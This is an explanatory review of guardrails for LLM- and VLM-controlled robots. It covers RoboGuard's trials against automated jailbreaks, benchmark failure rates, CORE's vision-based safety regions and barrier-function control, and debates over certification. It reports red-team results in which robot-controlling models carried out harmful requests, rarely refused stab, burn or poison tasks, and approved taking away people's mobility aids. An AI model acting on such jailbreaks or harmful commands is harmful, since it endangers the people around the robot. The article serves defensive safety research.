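The researchers then tested RoboGuard on a real Clearpath Jackal, the small wheeled robot from the SPINE trials. The automated jailbreak succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on, and the robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. The trials also showed why the constraints have to change during a mission. In one, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, the LLM wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

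A perfect score in 35 trials is limited evidence of reliability. A guardrail that failed 8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 35 independent trials, and these trials were less varied than that, with five wordings of each of seven behaviors. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result on the real robot to the simulated scenarios being harder.

Each RoboGuard check took one query to the LLM and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developing an attack took 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. The paper presents this difference as an additional burden on attackers. The comparison is too favorable to RoboGuard because RoboGuard must run again whenever the map or the plan changes, while an attacker may be able to reuse a prompt that works.

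### Results from other groups

Taheri and colleagues also repeated the automated attack on the original 70 requests. RoboGuard let 4 of them through (5.7%), and it let 7 through (10%) when the attacker could see its internal decisions. Both rates are about double those in the original paper, but with so few failures the difference could be due to chance.

The same study also included a simpler system, a single LLM that reviewed each plan and sent it back for correction, without formal logic. It let 3 of the 70 requests through, and 4 when the attacker could see its decisions. On the longer mixed requests, RoboGuard did better, with harm in 9.3% of cases against 14.4% for the LLM reviewer. There is strong evidence, then, that RoboGuard protects a robot much better than no guardrail, but little evidence that its automaton improves on an LLM reviewer. One advantage of the automaton is that an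 engineer can read the constraints and see exactly why a plan failed.

RoboGuard did much worse in a household simulator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails on 300 harmful instructions under five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner, harm occurred in 47.7% of cases without a guardrail and 23.9% with RoboGuard. But RoboGuard didn't intervene at all in 82% of cases, and its interventions in the other 18% can explain at most 18 points of the 24-point drop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard requesting a new plan after it rejects one, but that can't help when it rejects nothing, so part of the drop remains unexplained.

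The setting may explain much of the weak detection. A Jackal does harm mainly by going where it shouldn't, which a constraint on a region can prevent. In the simulator, dangers included fire, electric shock and poisoning, which depend on how the robot handles particular objects. The requirement that a guardrail work with any planner is therefore harder to meet than the original paper suggests. Ravichandran and colleagues considered it satisfied by design and tested only one planner, SPINE.

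The benchmark also shows that a guardrail can easily make a robot safer but less useful. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot takes it, reduced harm to 5.8% but blocked 91% of safe instructions. RoboGuard blocked far fewer, 3.3% with another planning model, DeepSeek-V3.2. But it was slow: its checks added 7.6 seconds to an average safe task with GPT-4o, and tasks took 2.8 times as long overall. That delay is acceptable before a robot sets off, but too long when it must react to someone stepping in front of it.

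### Who writes the constraints

An earlier system from Brown University was more cautious at the step where RoboGuard is weakest. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (ICRA 2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues had people state every constraint in English. An LLM translated the sentences into LTL, and experts checked the formulas. An automaton then monitored the robot's plan one action at a time. When it blocked an action, the planner received an LLM-generated explanation of the violation and tried another action. The planner had to replace only the action that broke a constraint, which is a finer-grained response than RoboGuard's algorithm provides as printed.

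With formulas verified by experts, the robot violated no constraints in two sets of simulated household tests. Without that check, it obeyed all its constraints in 84% of runs in one set and 94% in the other. When the planner was only given the constraints in its instructions, the figure was 56% in both sets. On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the safety chip again achieved 100%, compared with 34% for the planner with only written instructions. Yang and colleagues assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures in the robot trials, and they didn't test the system against attackers.

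The 6% and 16% of runs that went wrong without the experts roughly indicate the risk in RoboGuard's approach. Its LLM must both choose the constraints and write them in LTL, and nobody checks them before the robot moves. Skipping that check lets RoboGuard respond to a person or construction site that nobody knew about when the mission began, since an expert could hardly approve new formulas each time the map changed.

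Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, object that checking plans against constraints catches only what an engineer thought to check. The objection applies more to the safety chip than to RoboGuard, whose LLM can work out that a hammer might injure someone. But RoboGuard still depends on a designer for its general rules, and it will miss any danger they don't cover. Obi and colleagues' system, SafeGate, examines the user's command for hazards before planning begins, and can refuse the command or ask for missing information. It can therefore consider the user's purpose, which RoboGuard can't, but its LLM has to read text that an attacker may have written.

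Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge three limits. As maps and rule sets grow, the LLM has more to reason about and more chances to miss something. LTL is also poorly suited to cases where safety depends on the physics of motion, such as how fast a robot can pass a person and still stop in time. They suggest using another formal language in those cases, since the two-stage design doesn't depend on LTL. Finally, RoboGuard needs an accurate map. It keeps the user's words away from the second LLM, but all of that LLM's information about the surroundings comes from the robot's sensors and mapping software. If the detector misses a person, no constraint will protect them. Ravichandran's next safety framework, CORE, starts from the connection between what a robot sees and which rules apply.

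## Safety rules inferred from what the robot sees

RoboGuard can protect only the people and places that the mapping software has recorded, and a designer has to write its general rules. In February 2026, Ravichandran and colleagues released CORE (Contextual Safety Reasoning and Enforcement), which works directly from camera images and needs no map or site-specific rules. CORE adjusts the robot's speed and direction as it drives, whereas RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan beforehand.

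### From an image to a boundary

A fixed prompt lists five kinds of things for a VLM to look for: solid obstacles, signs of a nearby hazard, people or objects the robot should keep away from, objects arranged to close off an area, and surfaces meant for travel. For each image, the VLM writes a short justification and then marks safe and unsafe regions with four operators.

| Operator | Region it marks | When the VLM should use it |
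|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | The surface itself | Safe if people intend it for travel, otherwise unsafe |
| NEAR(desk) | The object itself | Unsafe for any solid object |
| AROUND(wet_floor_sign) | The object and a margin around it | Unsafe for hazards and people |
| BETWEEN(cone) | The area spanned by several such objects | Unsafe if they form a line or perimeter |

A segmentation model, which outlines named objects in an image, then finds the matching pixels. CORE combines the safe regions and removes the unsafe ones from them, so the floor between two cones counts as unsafe even though the rest of the floor is safe. Depth readings place the pixels on a grid of 20-centimeter squares, seen from above. Each square keeps a running count of safe and unsafe observations, and its estimated safety is

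p = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe).

A square with six safe observations and two unsafe ones has p = 6/8 = 0.75. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the robot may enter. It could also enter with six safe and five unsafe observations, where p ≈ 0.55. This threshold lets the robot enter whenever most observations are safe, although missing a hazard is usually worse than taking a needless detour.

The margin for AROUND has a fixed size in pixels, not in meters. CORE uses depth readings between three and seven meters, and a given number of pixels covers more than twice as much width at seven meters as at three. The space the robot leaves around a person therefore depends partly on how far away the robot was when it saw them.

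### Limiting the robot's motion

The last step uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function h that is non-negative where the robot is safe. In CORE, h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, with a minus sign if the robot is outside it. Ten times a second, the software takes the velocity that the ordinary controller wants, u_nom, and looks for the closest velocity u that obeys a limit on how fast h may fall:

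minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −0.25h.

Suppose the controller is driving the robot straight at a row of cones at 0.35 m/s. The limit has no effect until the robot is 1.4 meters from the boundary. At 0.8 meters, it caps the speed toward the boundary at 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m/s, and at 0.4 meters the cap is 0.1 m/s. The robot keeps slowing down and, if the boundary is in the right place, never crosses it. The limit doesn't affect motion along the boundary, so the robot can still drive past the cones.

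Inside the safe area, standing still always satisfies the limit, so the software can find a permitted velocity. But stopping can still cause harm, as RoboGuard's example of a blocked doorway showed. CORE's regions restrict where the robot may be, but not how long it may stay there. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest adding a temporal logic for situations that change over time.

CORE works regardless of how the controller computes the robot's velocity. This is useful because robotics is moving from separate perception, planning and control software toward large models that combine all three, as *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes. A model that turns images directly into motion may produce no written plan for a guardrail like RoboGuard to check. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several systems that attach CBFs to such models.

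### Results in simulation and on a robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six unsafe tasks, the controller steered the robot into an area closed off by cones, within a meter of a working forklift, toward a wet floor sign, close to a person, over a curb instead of up the ramp, or across grass. Six safe tasks tested whether CORE would interfere with ordinary driving. Each task ran five times from different starting positions. The table shows how often the robot avoided the hazard or, in safe tasks, finished the trip.

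| Version | Unsafe tasks | Safe tasks | All 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| CORE given the correct rules in advance | 96.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Rules fixed in advance by an LLM | 16.6% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Obstacle avoidance scored zero because the researchers chose hazards that a robot can encounter without colliding with anything. The comparison with fixed rules is more informative, but an LLM wrote those rules without seeing the site, so they were generic, such as avoiding hazard indicators. Someone who knew the building could have written better ones. The version with the correct rules did slightly better than CORE, though CORE has the advantage that nobody has to know the site first.

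CORE failed three times in simulation. Two trials were unsafe because the VLM detected the hazard too late. In one of them, a wet floor sign was visible in the image, but the VLM listed the floor, a trash can and a table and concluded that there were no hazards. In the third, noise in the depth data created a phantom obstacle that blocked a safe route.

In laboratory trials on a Boston Dynamics Spot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials (86.6%) and did equally well on safe and unsafe tasks. Obstacle avoidance alone again scored 50%. The VLM caused only one of CORE's four failures, by writing a rule that was too strict. In the other three, the software put a hazard in the wrong place or misidentified an object. Spot's depth readings were so sparse and noisy that the researchers used another neural network to fill them in.

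The researchers also compared VLMs on 100 images. CORE uses Google's Gemma 3 27B from 2025, which described safe regions correctly 91% of the time and unsafe regions 85% of the time, and took 4.1 seconds on average. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds, but its score on unsafe regions fell to 67%. Qwen3-VL 30B, which reasons at length before answering, took 26.6 seconds and scored only 73%. Without written justifications in its answers, Gemma's score fell to 77% on unsafe regions and 61% on safe ones, so the justifications helped most in recognizing safe regions.

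Including the time needed to locate the regions, a full update took about five seconds. The robot covers less than two meters in that time, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about seven, which is CORE's entire sensing range. CORE also discards readings closer than three meters, because nearby objects block the camera's view and make the VLM's answers less reliable. As a result, someone who steps out two meters ahead of the robot isn't added to the grid. The trials show that CORE can handle fixed hazards at low speed, but they provide much less evidence about how it would perform in crowded places. Ravichandran and colleagues propose shortening the delay with distillation, the technique behind PRISM.

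Another way to cope with the delay is to give the VLM a simpler task. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the VLM produces a single number for how cautious the robot should be, and the software uses it to adjust the factor that CORE fixes at 0.25. The controller keeps running while the VLM computes a new one. The number can make the robot slow down in a risky scene, but it can't specify an area to avoid, such as the one behind a row of cones.

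Researchers working on robot arms have reached a design closer to CORE's. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses a VLM to find dangerous pairs of objects, then uses segmentation and depth to turn each hazard into a region the arm avoids. Systems that reasoned from text alone rejected more tasks the arm could have done safely, which supports CORE's premise that safety rules should come from what the robot sees. The arm system is also limited to a fixed vocabulary of spatial relations, and its developers leave hazards that grow with exposure time to future work.

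### The 90% guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that the robot will stay out of unsafe regions on at least 90% of its trips. It depends on two main assumptions. The VLM and the mapping software must detect a hazard before the robot enters it, since a CBF can't keep a robot out of a region it is already in. The researchers must also know how often the VLM detects hazards.

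The proof follows the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and c and ℓ are positive constants. This quantity grows as the robot approaches the hazard and reaches c/ℓ when it gets there. If its expected value never rises above a tenth of c/ℓ, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the hazard to 10%. The researchers checked that condition as follows:

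1. Gemma had described 85% of unsafe regions correctly in the image test. To allow for chance in that sample, the researchers lowered the detection rate to 75%.
2. They imagined a robot driving straight at a hazard four meters away at 0.35 m/s, with a new answer from the VLM about every three seconds. That gives it at least three looks at the hazard.
3. They treated the looks as independent. The chance of missing the hazard in all three would then be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The condition in the proof is stricter, because it also penalizes detections that come when the robot is already close, but the researchers found constants that satisfied it for a risk of 10%.

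The weakest step is the assumption that the VLM's errors are independent. A VLM that misses a sign in one image may well miss it in the next, which shows nearly the same scene. The theorem allows for this by reserving part of the risk for settings in which the VLM can't be trusted. The main text describes reserving a third, but the calculation in the appendix reserves none, which the researchers call "not conservative". If the VLM always failed in a quarter of settings and never elsewhere, its detection rate would still be 75%, but the guarantee would fall to 75% of trips.

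The timing is also optimistic. With the measured delay of 4.1 seconds, the robot would get two looks, not three, over four meters. Because CORE discards readings closer than three meters, a hazard would also have to be in view from farther away than in the calculation.

The paper presents the simulated trials as empirical support, since the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 unsafe trials. But the 95% confidence interval for that result is about 78% to 99%, so the true rate could be well below the guaranteed 90%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 30 trials were six tasks repeated five times each. The trials are also little evidence of how often the VLM would fail in untested settings.

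### Why refusals are not enough

The requests in CORE's unsafe tasks were harmless as text. An instruction to drive to a certain point, for example, was dangerous only because the floor on the way was wet, as a sign indicated. "Beyond alignment: Why robotic foundation models need context-aware safety", an April 2026 article in *Science Robotics* by Robey and colleagues, with Ravichandran as second author, focuses on this distinction. As GRASP Lab summarizes the argument, developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests that are dangerous almost everywhere, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, but a robot also has to recognize when its surroundings make an ordinary request dangerous.

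Refusal training is also unreliable when the request is openly harmful, as the jailbreaks of October 2024 showed. The problem persists in newer models. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a September 2026 test by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 controlled real robot arms. In 300 trials across five hazardous tasks, the models explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. GPT-4o, by contrast, had stopped nearly all the plain harmful requests in the RoboGuard trials, so a model's refusals in one robot system do not reliably predict its behavior in another.

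*Beyond alignment* proposes three safeguards. Developers should put explicit safety rules, sometimes called a constitution, in the model's instructions. They should add checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. They should also train models on data about which actions are safe in which circumstances.

The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Written instructions did poorly on their own in the Brown University tests of the safety chip. The evidence is stronger for checks such as RoboGuard, which examines plans, and CORE, which limits motion, but Ravichandran and his colleagues tested the two separately. For safety-focused training data, the PRISM paper suggested building safety into distillation but did not try it.

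Ravichandran told GRASP Lab that the protections on robots working around people should account for context and uncertainty, because "even reasonable instructions can lead to harm." On his website, he also lists adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, as a focus of his safety research. RoboGuard's trials tested this with jailbreaks, but CORE's trials did not test it, because none of them tried to deceive the VLM.

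Hassani, one of Ravichandran's co-authors, told GRASP Lab that safety has to extend across the whole system and can't rest on one guardrail at the end. Another co-author, Barez (2026), argues in *AI robots can go rogue* for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. He also wants regulators to decide who is liable when a robot injures someone, because he thinks companies will otherwise put rapid deployment ahead of safety.

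CORE only partly meets Barez's demand. The CBF is conventional mathematics, but a VLM sets the boundaries, so when the VLM missed the wet floor sign, the CBF had no boundary to enforce. A simpler system that kept a fixed distance from every detected person would not depend on the VLM, but it would have ignored the sign, the cones and the grass. A robot in a hospital probably needs both, with the simpler system as a fallback.

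### Separate checks and outside certification

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Chen and colleagues propose such an arrangement. They distinguish three kinds of safety: action safety, such as avoiding collisions; decision safety, which covers whether an action is appropriate in its context; and human-centered safety, which covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A "decision gate" would screen plans, and an "action gate" would limit motor commands. Every command would have to pass through these gates to reach the motors.

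The paper places RoboGuard among the methods that check decisions but can't guarantee physical safety during execution. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, on voice-controlled exoskeleton arms, also concludes that checking decisions alone can't guarantee physical safety, but it describes RoboGuard's four requirements for a guardrail as a reference for later work.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. Their software instead puts a moving zone around the child, with a clearance of one meter rather than the 0.3 meters used for collisions alone. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. CORE already turns a judgment about meaning into a region that a controller can enforce, but it can't choose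 another destination, so the robot stops at the boundary if its goal lies beyond the cones. As future work, Ravichandran and colleagues suggest passing CORE's findings to the planner.

Kim and colleagues also want a guardrail to be independent of the model it checks, with no shared parameters and as little shared training data as possible, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. The main RoboGuard trials didn't meet this standard. GPT-4o served as both planner and guardrail, so both could miss a hazard that it doesn't recognize. Kim and colleagues admit that independence is hard to ensure even between models from different companies. They support their design with scenarios rather than experiments, so it is not yet clear how much the extra layers would help.

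Other researchers want proof of safety before anyone deploys a robot. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several LLMs on tasks that robots might perform around people. Lindahl (2025) reports that every model failed and that they overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The researchers call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Under their framework, a system that fails a safety test is unsafe to deploy until its developers have found and dealt with the causes.

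That standard is stricter than the one in Ravichandran's papers, which measure how much a safeguard reduces harm. RoboGuard stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the remaining failures would still need an explanation before certification. CORE's developers would have to find out why the VLM recognized the wet floor sign in four trials and missed it in the fifth. For general-purpose models that can't pass, Azeem and colleagues offer the more attainable alternative of validating the robot for one defined setting. But CORE is meant to work in settings nobody has defined in advance, and a certificate for one hospital would not show that it is safe in a warehouse.

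They also found that some of the LLMs they tested labeled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, and they cite audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. CORE relies on a VLM to decide who needs extra space and on a segmentation model to find them. If either model works less well for some people, the robot will pass closer to them. The CORE trials can't show whether this happens, because only one of the six unsafe tasks in simulation involved a person.

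Certifiers would also have to decide which dangers to test for. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that most current work addresses malfunction, misuse and immediate physical harm, but that advanced models in general-purpose robots could pose much larger risks, like those that AI safety researchers study in the most capable language models. CORE was designed for a narrower problem. As of October 2026, the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) still listed it as a preprint.
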